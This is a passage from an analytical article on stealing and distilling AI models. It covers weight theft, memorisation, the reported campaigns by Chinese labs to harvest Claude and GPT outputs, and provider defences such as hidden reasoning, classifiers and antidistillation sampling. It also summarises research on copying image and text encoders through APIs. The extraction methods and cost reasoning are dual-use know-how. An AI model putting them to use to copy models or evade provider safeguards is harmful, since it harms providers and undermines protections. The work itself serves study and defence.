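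A large model's file takes longer to copy over a network, which helps the defender a little, though not against an insider who can walk out with a disk. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 1.6 terabytes. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about a day and a half, but if the owner limits unexplained outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, it takes nearly five months.

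The thief then needs hardware to run the model. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 of them. Denain and Wu assume that such a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to rent. Running one copy would cost roughly $260,000 to $530,000 a year, which is affordable for an intelligence agency or a medium-sized company that wants the model for its own use. Serving the public would cost far more. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion running its models in 2025, and a thief with as many customers would have to pay that too.

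The most plausible thieves are thus states and rival AI companies that already have large numbers of chips. They could also retrain the model, for instance to remove its refusals, while API customers can't freely do so. A company that offered the stolen model to the public would risk exposure, since models derived from the same weights tend to give the same made-up answers to questions about obscure facts. Li used this similarity to distinguish models that share weights from separately trained ones by their answers alone.

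In two well-known leaks, the weights came from people who had legitimate access. Meta gave its first LLaMA models to selected researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the files online. In early 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. Neither model was at the frontier. A state that stole a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, so public cases are a poor guide to how often such thefts happen.

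### Memorised text

A large language model repeating memorised training text is a separate problem from someone copying the model. It harms the people who wrote the text or appear in it, who may have no connection with the company that deployed the model. Protecting the weights doesn't help them if the model still repeats the text in response to queries, and an attacker who obtains a memorised email is no closer to copying the model.

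Larger models can memorise more. Li cites estimates that language models can store about 2 to 3.6 bits of information per parameter, which is 400 to 720 gigabytes for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. If the training data consisted of 15 trillion tokens of about four bytes each, or 60 terabytes, the model could hold only about 1% of it verbatim, even if it stored nothing else, but that is still an enormous amount of text. Li also reports earlier findings that larger models memorise more of their training data and remember rarer facts.

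Providers keep their training data secret, but a long passage that a model reproduces exactly is strong evidence that the passage was in that data. This may interest an author with a copyright claim, though scattered passages are of little use to a rival trying to reconstruct the whole dataset.

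## Copying the abilities of frontier models

A developer can copy a frontier model's abilities without its weights by sending it a large number of tasks, saving the answers and training their own model on them. This is the only kind of extraction with a public record of large-scale use against commercial models. Whether the copying was worthwhile depends on how much the data improved the copiers' models, but AI companies have published far less about that than about how much data the copiers collected.

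### Who collected what

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on answers from its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these companies had no lawful way to buy the answers.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censors |
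| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Most of the traffic targeted coding and "agentic" work, which means carrying out a long task in many steps, for instance by editing files and running programs. Anthropic regards these as the abilities that most set Claude apart. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

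The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a programmer who uses Claude every day could reach in a month or two. A query limit low enough to stop the copying would also stop ordinary customers, so the kind of limit that would protect a small classifier does little to protect a frontier model.

MiniMax's behaviour shows how quickly a copied ability loses value. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running and released a new model before it ended. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model.

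The next campaign to become public targeted OpenAI's reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The operation had grown to 15,000 users by July 28, when OpenAI shut it down. Even if each of the 16,000 prompts had returned 25,000 tokens, the two days would have yielded only 400 million tokens, a small amount compared with the February campaigns.

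OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and doesn't know whether the rest was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding details for security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but reported no reply. Anthropic disclosed more in February, when it described the kinds of evidence it had relied on, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, although outsiders can't check the data.

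The broadest accusation comes from three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic accused. According to the agencies, the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

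China rejected the advisory within days. China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) reports the reply of Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, which Stan (2026) summarizes in the title *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the two governments were preparing for talks at the time, so neither was a disinterested source.

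### Problems of timing

Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). At least eight of the twelve American models were released after both, from Claude 3.7 in February 2025 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Three (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) were released after mid-2025, when the agencies' period ends.

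A charitable reading is that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek published an updated R1 in May 2025 and several new versions of V3 later that year, and these could have learned from some of the models on the list. The charitable reading weakens another of the agencies' claims, though. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the report on the original V3, and hardly any of the listed models except the older GPT-4 ones existed when DeepSeek trained it. (The figure also covers only the final training run, as DeepSeek's report stated openly.)

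The list for Moonshot contains a different kind of error. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so training on its answers isn't extraction in any useful sense.

Timing is also central to the dispute about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released as an open-weight model in July 2026. US officials soon called it the product of stolen intellectual property. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some also pointed to the model's technical innovations. In September the agencies went further and wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

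Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Olmo 3 and writes about open models, disagrees. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he concludes from the release dates that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3, though it could help later models. Both accounts could be partly true, since Moonshot may have collected Fable 5's answers too late to help K3 much. Dated request logs and a record of K3's training data would settle the question, but neither side has published them.

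Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude, and Lambert takes this as a sign that their developers trained them on Claude's output. It is reasonable evidence that the training data included such text. It is weaker evidence of how the text got there, because people have posted many chatbot conversations on the web, and it doesn't show how much the text improved the models.

### From imitating style to copying reasoning

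Early research suggested that the gain would be small. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the copies closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the collected answers covered well. The copies had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from building a better base model than from collecting more answers.

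Results from 2025 look very different. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on 30 problems from a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 26.7% to 50%. That is only seven more right answers, but the model also improved on other tests.

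In a larger experiment that involved no theft, DeepSeek trained another 32-billion-parameter open model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from its own model R1. The trained model solved 72.6% of the same competition problems. A model with the same base reached only 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for right answers. For a developer with a modest model and a much stronger teacher, copying the teacher's reasoning was both cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning.

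Differences in training data and base models help reconcile these studies. A reasoning trace includes every step, while a final answer gives only the result, so traces give the copy many more useful examples of how to get from one step to the next. The base models of 2025 were also far stronger than those of 2023. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the model in *s1* must already have contained most of the knowledge it needed, and the training mainly taught it to work through a problem at length. Chat transcripts did so little to improve the factual knowledge of the 2023 copies because a model has to store each obscure fact separately. The finding that imitation works best on the tasks it covers still holds, and the companies in Anthropic's report seem to have acted on it by sending millions of coding tasks.

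The most direct evidence about a current frontier model comes from Anthropic's own test, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). The test used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software faults. A copy trained on the complete reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while a copy trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%, failing on over 40% more tasks. The complete traces are therefore much more useful to a copier than summaries. The scores don't show how much either copy gained from Claude, since that depends on what the same model would have scored without any of Claude's text.

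### Why the gain may be shrinking

Lambert thinks that distillation from closed models has a real effect, but a limited one that is getting smaller. The argument rests on how developers now train a model after its first, general training. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers. If the teacher wrote the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $q$ is the copy's probability for each token, training minimises

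$$L=-\sum_t \log q\,(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. This is the ordinary loss for training on hard labels, applied one token at a time. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which Lambert wrote in response to Anthropic's February accusations, points out that Hinton and colleagues' original form of distillation isn't possible here, because the APIs of closed models don't reveal the full probabilities.

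Reinforcement learning comes next, and takes up a growing share of the computing. In its simplest form, it changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log q\,(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for an answer. The symbol $y\sim q$ means that the model in training has to write the answers itself. Generating them accounts for most of the computing cost, and text from Claude can't replace them. Copied answers therefore give a model a better starting point for this stage but don't let its developer skip it.

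A copier could still get the reward from the victim by asking it to grade the answers. Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude in this way, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that distillation during reinforcement learning was becoming more important. In his second article, Lambert replies to Thompson that the strongest models are too expensive for grading on that scale, that such grading is unreliable, and that DeepSeek's few samples were probably for a small experiment. The first objection could weaken if prices fall, since a grade is much shorter than the answer being graded.

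Newer training methods also work better with a teacher that the developer controls. In on-policy distillation, the copy writes an answer and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. Anyone can do this with an open-weight teacher, but not with a closed API that returns only its own text, which doesn't provide those probabilities.

Lambert also doubts that the strongest model is always the best teacher. Teams that build fully open models have struggled to replace their teacher models with more capable ones, and have sometimes found that a smaller model's answers work better. Training on some teachers' text can make the copy worse. If training on open-weight models' answers works nearly as well, a developer has less reason to copy Claude or GPT illegally.

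On Lambert's account, copying remains most useful when a developer enters a field where it is far behind. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American companies have a large lead. A first set of worked solutions from a frontier model could get a rival started. A company that already has a good coding model and a full training process gains less from additional code examples.

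Anthropic and the US agencies see a much larger effect. Anthropic attributes a significant part of the Chinese companies' rapid progress to American models, and uses this to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips, which a copier also needs to train on what it collects. Lambert, too, thinks restricting chip sales would matter far more than trying to stop distillation. None of these parties is neutral, since Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and Lambert builds open models with the help of synthetic data (training text that another model wrote). Their figures don't really conflict. Lambert agrees that Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, but considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. "Critical core" seems a poor description of that amount, unless DeepSeek collected far more from other providers or through accounts that Anthropic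 missed.

The dispute was still open in the autumn. Lambert (2026) devotes a chapter of the podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* to whether distillation explains the gap between Chinese and American models. Training the same large model with and without the copied data would answer the question better than any estimate of how much data was copied, but only the accused companies could run that experiment on the models in dispute.

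### What the tokens cost

If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumed, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens from their combined total of about 16.4 million exchanges. That is at least a thousand times as much as Gudibande and colleagues used in 2023.

The table uses a price of $20 per million for these tokens, which is what Google charges for output from its flagship model. Anthropic's prices differ from Google's and vary by model, so the results are accurate only to within a factor of about two. They are probably too high, because many of the tokens in a long coding task are input, which costs less than output.

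| Data | Tokens | Cost at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges | 1.5–3.75 billion | $30,000–75,000 |
| The supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 | 20 billion | $400,000 |
| MiniMax's 13 million exchanges | 130–325 billion | $2.6–6.5 million |
| MiniMax and Moonshot together | 150–400 billion | $3–8 million |

At the high estimate, MiniMax's copied data would have cost about 5% of the $141 million that the company spent on research and development computing in the year to September 2025. The copying would therefore have paid for itself if it saved 5% of that computing, before counting legal risk and the work of turning raw answers into useful training data. That work isn't trivial, because a developer has to write suitable prompts, filter the answers and test which ones help.

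Distillation can be worth the money for Chinese companies even if Lambert is right that it isn't decisive for them, because a small saving is enough to justify it. Building the teacher model from scratch is not an alternative, since Anthropic spent roughly $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, over 600 times the high estimate for the cost of MiniMax's data.

Human-written answers would also cost far more. If each of the 16.4 million answers took a skilled person an hour to write, at $50 an hour, the total cost would be $820 million.

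The more serious alternative is to generate the training data with an open-weight model. For most companies, open-weight models make copying a frontier model pointless, since they can download one that is only a few months behind the frontier and use it directly. But several of the accused companies, including DeepSeek, publish the leading open-weight models themselves, so they can't catch up with the frontier by downloading one. Only the closed American models are clearly ahead of theirs, and the developers of those models won't license them for this purpose.

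They are also short of chips. A company that can't buy enough hardware may have money it can't spend on computing power, and Lambert describes API access as one of the few other ways to get more computing power. Claude's answers are computed on Anthropic's chips, so when chips are scarce, the data is worth more to the copier than its price in dollars suggests.

Lambert's estimate covers only the accounts that Anthropic had identified by February, and later figures suggest that the trade was larger. 许 reports that by October Anthropic had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, worth up to $20 million per trillion at the price used above. Anthropic called the lost revenue meaningful and admitted that providers have a financial incentive to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers.

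### Defences that raise the price

Providers can't hide their models' answers from paying users, but they can hide the reasoning. Google stopped showing users the full reasoning traces of its Gemini models, probably in part because of distillation, according to Interconnects. By Anthropic's figures, a model copied using summaries instead of full traces scores 8.6 points lower on the software benchmark. Hiding the traces also prevents honest users from checking how a model reached its answer, and researchers can't get the data to repeat the *s1* experiment with a current closed model.

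Hiding a model's reasoning helps only if distillers cannot extract it, so most of the newer defences protect the reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more specific statement that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is now "10 to 100 times lower". The measures include restrictions on access to the reasoning, automatic classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

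Suppose a copier must now pay for 10 to 100 times as many requests to get the same amount of reasoning, so its costs rise in proportion. The earlier campaigns, which cost $3 million to $8 million, would then cost $30 million to $800 million. The top of that range is as much as a final training run for a frontier model. Anthropic has charged for many of the requests it blocks since September 24, which makes this assumption more realistic. Few companies would pay that much for data that improves only one stage of training.

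The estimate depends on Anthropic's figure, which covers only the harvesting that the company can detect and so would miss copiers who have found a way round the new measures. The figure also concerns reasoning, and copiers can still buy visible answers at the normal price. Anthropic warns that distillers may move to providers with weaker protection, which would help Anthropic without making frontier abilities harder to copy. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement, so at least two of the main targets are now more expensive to copy.

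Stronger account checks raise $C_{\text{risk}}$ and the cost of each query, since a copier has to replace every account it loses. Account checks alone were not enough in February, when Anthropic found 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Honest customers also have to prove who they are, which inconveniences students and start-ups more than large companies.

The agencies also recommend a more troubling measure, subtly altering the answers when a provider suspects distillation. The aim is to make the copied data less useful without alerting the copier. But an honest customer flagged by mistake wouldn't be alerted either, and may run a slightly worse program instead of complaining or using another service, as they could after a refusal. As with the noise that Caliber adds to an image classifier's scores, the flagged customer could suffer more than the thief.

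Antidistillation sampling is a more precise way of altering answers. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), who proposed it in *Antidistillation Sampling*, take advantage of the fact that a language model often has several good ways to continue a sentence. The provider keeps a small stand-in for the copier's model, with parameters $\theta$, and measures its loss $\ell(\theta)$ on a set of problems. Training the stand-in on a token $v$ would move its parameters a small distance in the direction $\nabla\log q_\theta(v)$. Its loss on the problems would then change roughly in proportion to

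$$d(v)=\nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla\log q_\theta(v)$$

A positive $d(v)$ means that learning from this token would make the stand-in worse. The provider's model then chooses its next token with probability proportional to

$$p(v)^{1/\tau}\,e^{\lambda\,d(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the model's own probability for the token, $\tau$ is the usual temperature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

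Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and $d$ is −0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the other two. With $\tau$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1, the new probabilities are about 0.38, 0.61 and 0.01. The second token, which was almost as likely as the first, is now the most likely, and the third is still very unlikely. Over thousands of tokens, these small changes produce a trace that reads normally but is poor training data for a copy. In tests on mathematics problems, copies trained on such traces lost far more accuracy than the model that generated them.

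A larger $\lambda$ eventually makes the model's own answers worse, and the provider has to run the stand-in alongside the main model. The defence also depends on the stand-in resembling the copier's model closely enough. Unlike the agencies' proposal, it can apply to every customer equally, so nobody suffers from a mistaken accusation, but any loss in quality then affects all of them.

Anthropic's measures also affect honest customers. Some developers have had to change their software to work with the new restrictions on reasoning. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand, but a company that sends 100,000 requests a day could still have almost 100 blocked, and may have to pay for them.

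Providers have another reason to accept such costs. Anthropic argues that distilled models have come out without comparable safeguards and could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The copier doesn't pay for that harm and so has no financial reason to consider it, which means that a campaign that barely breaks even for a rival could still do serious harm to everyone else. The size of the danger, like that of the commercial loss, depends on how much the copied data adds to what the rival could have built anyway, which is disputed.

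### Contracts and the law

The clearest rule against distilling a frontier model is in the terms of service of the large American companies, which forbid customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models. For years the rule had little effect. Lambert recalls that academics and open-model developers in the United States worried about it a good deal in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry had faded by late 2024 and no company had taken action against any of the smaller developers.

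Other legal protections are hard to apply to distillation. A federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for US copyright, so a company would have difficulty claiming copyright in text that its model wrote. Trade secret law offers more protection to a company that hides its model's reasoning traces. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers secrets obtained by misrepresentation, which could include lying to open an account. However, the act treats reverse engineering as legitimate, and an answer sold to any customer is unlikely to qualify as a secret.

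Toner (2026) discussed distillation in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. The September 2026 advisory is guidance and creates no new offence or penalty, and all three immediate actions it recommends are for AI companies to take.

Legal risk does little to deter a company in China from copying a model. An American court could rule against the company, but the provider would have trouble collecting damages, and the company would most likely lose only accounts that it expected to lose anyway. Trade restrictions would hurt it more if it depends on foreign chips or customers. An American start-up has more to fear from a lawsuit and less to gain from copying, because it can lawfully buy both chips and access to the best models.

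The terms also don't match what people in the field consider acceptable. According to Toner, researchers regularly distil from the major companies' models, and this is largely seen as legitimate as long as they aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. A provider can't easily tell from the prompts why someone is sending them, so technical defences affect academics as well as rival companies unless the provider gives approved researchers separate access.

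## Whether general knowledge can be taken from a smaller network

Frontier models are expensive to query and increasingly well guarded, so an attacker might hope to get general abilities from a smaller, less protected model. Whether that works depends on what "general knowledge" means. A network can hold at least three kinds of knowledge that are useful beyond a single task: representations, which are ways of describing an input that many tasks can use; stored facts, such as the year a museum opened; and skills, such as working through a proof.

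### Copying an encoder

An encoder is a network that turns an input into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. Developers usually train encoders by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. In contrastive learning, a common form for images, they make two altered versions of each photograph, for instance by flipping it or changing its colours. They then train the network to give those two versions similar embeddings and different photographs dissimilar ones. A customer who wants to recognise traffic signs can train a small classifier on the embeddings of some labelled signs. Companies such as OpenAI, Cohere and Clarifai have sold embeddings through APIs.

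An attacker copies an encoder by sending it inputs, saving the embeddings and training another network to produce the same ones. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, did this with the loss

$$L=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\lVert f(x)-\hat f(x)\rVert+\lambda\,\lVert f(x)-\hat f(A(x))\rVert\Big]$$

where $f$ is the victim, $\hat f$ the copy, $D$ the attacker's images and $A(x)$ a randomly altered version of the image $x$. The second term saves money. Contrastive training makes the victim give an image and its altered version nearly the same embedding, so the attacker can reuse $f(x)$ instead of paying for a new query. In one test this reduced the number of queries from 252,500 to 2,500 with no loss of quality. A traffic-sign classifier built on the copy was 79.2% accurate, compared with 51.5% when the copy trained without altered images.

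An embedding gives an attacker much more information than a label does. The label "car" only groups a picture with other pictures of cars. An embedding may also place it near pictures of wet roads and red objects, because the encoder has to serve tasks its developer didn't foresee. A label from a set of ten classes carries at most $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits, while the encoders in these experiments returned between 512 and 2,048 numbers per image.

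In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) compared copying a model from its embeddings with copying it from its labels. They trained an encoder on CIFAR-10 photographs and copied it from its embeddings. They also added a final layer that turned the encoder into a CIFAR-10 classifier, and copied that from its labels. They then used both copies to recognise house numbers, a task neither copy had been trained for. The copy made from embeddings reached 69.6% accuracy, the one made from labels 38.1%, and the original encoder 65.1%. An attacker who sees embeddings can therefore take more general knowledge than one who sees only labels.

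Rounding outputs can hamper attacks on very small classifiers, but it does little to protect a network that outputs embeddings. When Liu and colleagues rounded every number in an embedding to one decimal place, the accuracy of honest customers' traffic-sign classifiers fell from 75.0% to 66.3%, while a copy trained on the rounded embeddings did slightly better than one trained on exact ones.

### How general the copies were

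The table gives results for a range of victims. Those for ResNet-50 come from Dziedzic and colleagues, the others from Liu and colleagues.

| Victim encoder | Queries | Later task | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on 50,000 small photographs | 2,500 | Traffic signs | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained on 1.2 million photographs | 250,000 | Clothing | 91.9% | 90.2% |
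| ResNet-50, as above | 250,000 | Photographs in 10 classes | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50, as above | 250,000 | Photographs in 100 classes | 71.5% | 57.0% |
| CLIP's image encoder, trained on 400 million captioned images | 113,000 | Traffic signs | 80.5% | 74.5% |
| Clarifai's paid encoder | 5,000 | Traffic signs | 61.0% | 58.2% |

ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 25 million, so both are small by current standards. The copy of ResNet-50 is almost as good as the original at recognising clothing but 14 points worse at sorting photographs into 100 classes. The harder tasks are the better test, because people pay for a general encoder so that they can use it on tasks they haven't thought of yet. Liu and colleagues used only digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs, so their copies may be less general than they appear.

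OpenAI trained CLIP for about 256,000 hours of graphics-chip time, while Liu and colleagues trained their copy in 54 hours. Copying Clarifai's encoder cost $16, while building and testing the four classifiers through its API cost $932. But Google's ImageNet encoder and CLIP, both free to download, were more accurate than Clarifai's encoder on all four tasks, so either would have been a better choice for these tasks than the $16 copy. On traffic signs they reached 75.3% and 80.5%, against Clarifai's 61.0%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that stealing the two public encoders has no practical relevance, and say they used them to show what might happen to private ones.

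An attacker who has images could also train an encoder on them without querying the victim model. In Liu and colleagues' test with 2,500 images, an encoder trained this way gave 71.4% accuracy on traffic signs, so querying the victim model added only about 8 points.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, got more out of each query by comparing images with one another. Write $t_i$ for the victim's embedding of image $i$ and $s_i$ for the copy's. For each image, their loss is

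$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_k)/\tau}+\sum_{k\ne i}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i,s_k)/\tau}}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss is small when the copy's embedding of an image is close to the victim's embedding of that image and far from the embeddings of all the others, which act as landmarks. With unfamiliar images, this raised the accuracy of a classifier built on the copy from 45.7% to 71.4%. Each theft cost about $12, compared with $55 to $61 for training the victim from scratch. That is a large saving in percentage terms, but nobody would risk a lawsuit for less than $50.

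### Commercial text encoders

Newer work targets models that companies sell. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (Tamber, Xian and Lin, 2024) describes copying the main text encoders of OpenAI and Cohere, which customers use for search. A search system computes an embedding for every document and for the user's query, then returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The researchers collected embeddings for 8.7 million queries and passages, paying OpenAI $88 and Cohere $68, and trained copies from BERT models with 110 million and 340 million parameters. Each theft cost less than $300, including computing.

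| Search quality (out of 100) | OpenAI's encoder | Copy | Cohere's encoder | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches like those in the attacker's data | 71.7 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| Average over 17 other collections | 52.5 | 46.7 | 52.8 | 47.1 |

The figures are for the larger copies. As with images, the copies did well on familiar material and lost more performance on other material. Cohere's encoder was easier to copy, probably because it also started from a version of BERT. The researchers guessed the link to BERT from a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that Cohere had published.

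A thief also seems to have little to gain here, because a developer may be able to match the paid models by starting from a small public one. Tamber and colleagues cite an encoder that other researchers built from the smaller BERT. It scored 55.1 on a standard search benchmark, against 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's.

A company that has already computed embeddings for millions of documents with Cohere's model can't search them with a different encoder, however good, because the two models' embeddings aren't comparable. It could search them with a faithful copy. When the copy embedded the queries and Cohere's model had embedded the documents, average quality on the other collections was 51.9, less than a point below the original. Using the copy would let the company stop paying for queries and keep them private. The company could instead recompute all the document embeddings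 with an open model, which is cheap at these prices unless the collection is huge.

### How many facts a small network can hold

Facts are subject to a stricter limit than representations. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a language model can store by inventing people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. Since they had generated the facts at random, they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. They trained models of different sizes on them and computed

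$$R=\frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}}+N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ the number of possible names, $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of facts about a person, and $P$ the number of parameters. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ measure how poorly the model predicts the names and the facts. If it predicts every fact perfectly, $p_2$ is 0 and each person adds $\log_2 S_0\approx 47.6$ bits. If it guesses at random, $e^{p_2}$ equals $S_0$ and the second term is 0.

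The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. These were facts the models could use, for example to answer a question about someone's birthday. The ratio was nearly the same for different architectures and for models between 1 million and 500 million parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, slightly beyond that range, it gives

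$$10^9\times 2\ \text{bits}=2\times10^9\ \text{bits}=250\ \text{megabytes}$$

or the details of about 40 million invented people. That is a good deal of information, but Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model would need no more than seven times as many parameters to hold everything in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

A real model of this size probably holds less. When the training text contained seven useless tokens for every useful one, and each fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. The billion-parameter model would then store about 6 megabytes. Marking the useful text with its source, such as a web address, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

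Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?*. For a billion parameters this is 450 megabytes. They measured something else, though, namely how much a trained model helps to compress its own training data. If a reference model gives a sequence $x$ the probability $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and the trained model gives it $p(x)$, the trained model has memorised about

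$$\log_2\frac{\max\{p(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

bits of it. Take 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without the trained model, it takes $64\times11=704$ bits to write them down. If 4 bits are enough with its help, the model holds the other 700. Morris and colleagues used random sequences so that nothing but memorisation could help. Their figure is a measure of raw storage, and a network filled with random strings would be useless to a thief. On ordinary text, their models memorised until they were full and then increasingly learned general patterns instead.

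Better training methods don't seem to increase the number of facts a model of a given size can store. Li, who uses trivia questions to estimate the size of closed models, also compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Models of the same size stored about as many facts in 2026 as in 2023, while their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Letting models reason before answering raised their factual scores by only 2.3 points on average.

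In the same data, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the share of facts a model knows. The largest open-weight model in the study has 1,600 times as many parameters as a billion-parameter network, so it should be roughly 50 points ahead on this trend. No extraction method can recover the missing facts from the small network, because it never stored them.

### Writing the facts out

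An attacker could still try to collect the facts a small model does hold by asking about one subject after another. The GPTKB project did something similar in 2024 with GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and collected about 100 million statements on 2.9 million subjects. Much of a model's knowledge can therefore be turned into a database, at least approximately.

But the database would mix facts with made-up answers. In Li's tests, the share of wrong answers reached 37% to 47% for questions about years, compared with less than 1% for capital cities. A thief can't tell which years are wrong without checking them against a reliable source, and anyone who has such a source could take the facts from it directly.

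The facts in a small general model are also the easiest to find elsewhere. A fact must appear many times in the training data for a model to learn it well, and Li found that models learn more about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more visits. If a small network can give the year a museum opened, the museum is probably famous. Stealing facts makes more sense if they come from private records, but then the attacker wants one company's secrets rather than general knowledge.

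Mistakes can also spread from model to model. Li found that Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 often gave the same wrong answers to obscure questions as GPT-4o and several open models. This may mean that Baidu trained ERNIE on text from a mixture of other models, though Li can't confirm it.

### Learning skills from a small teacher

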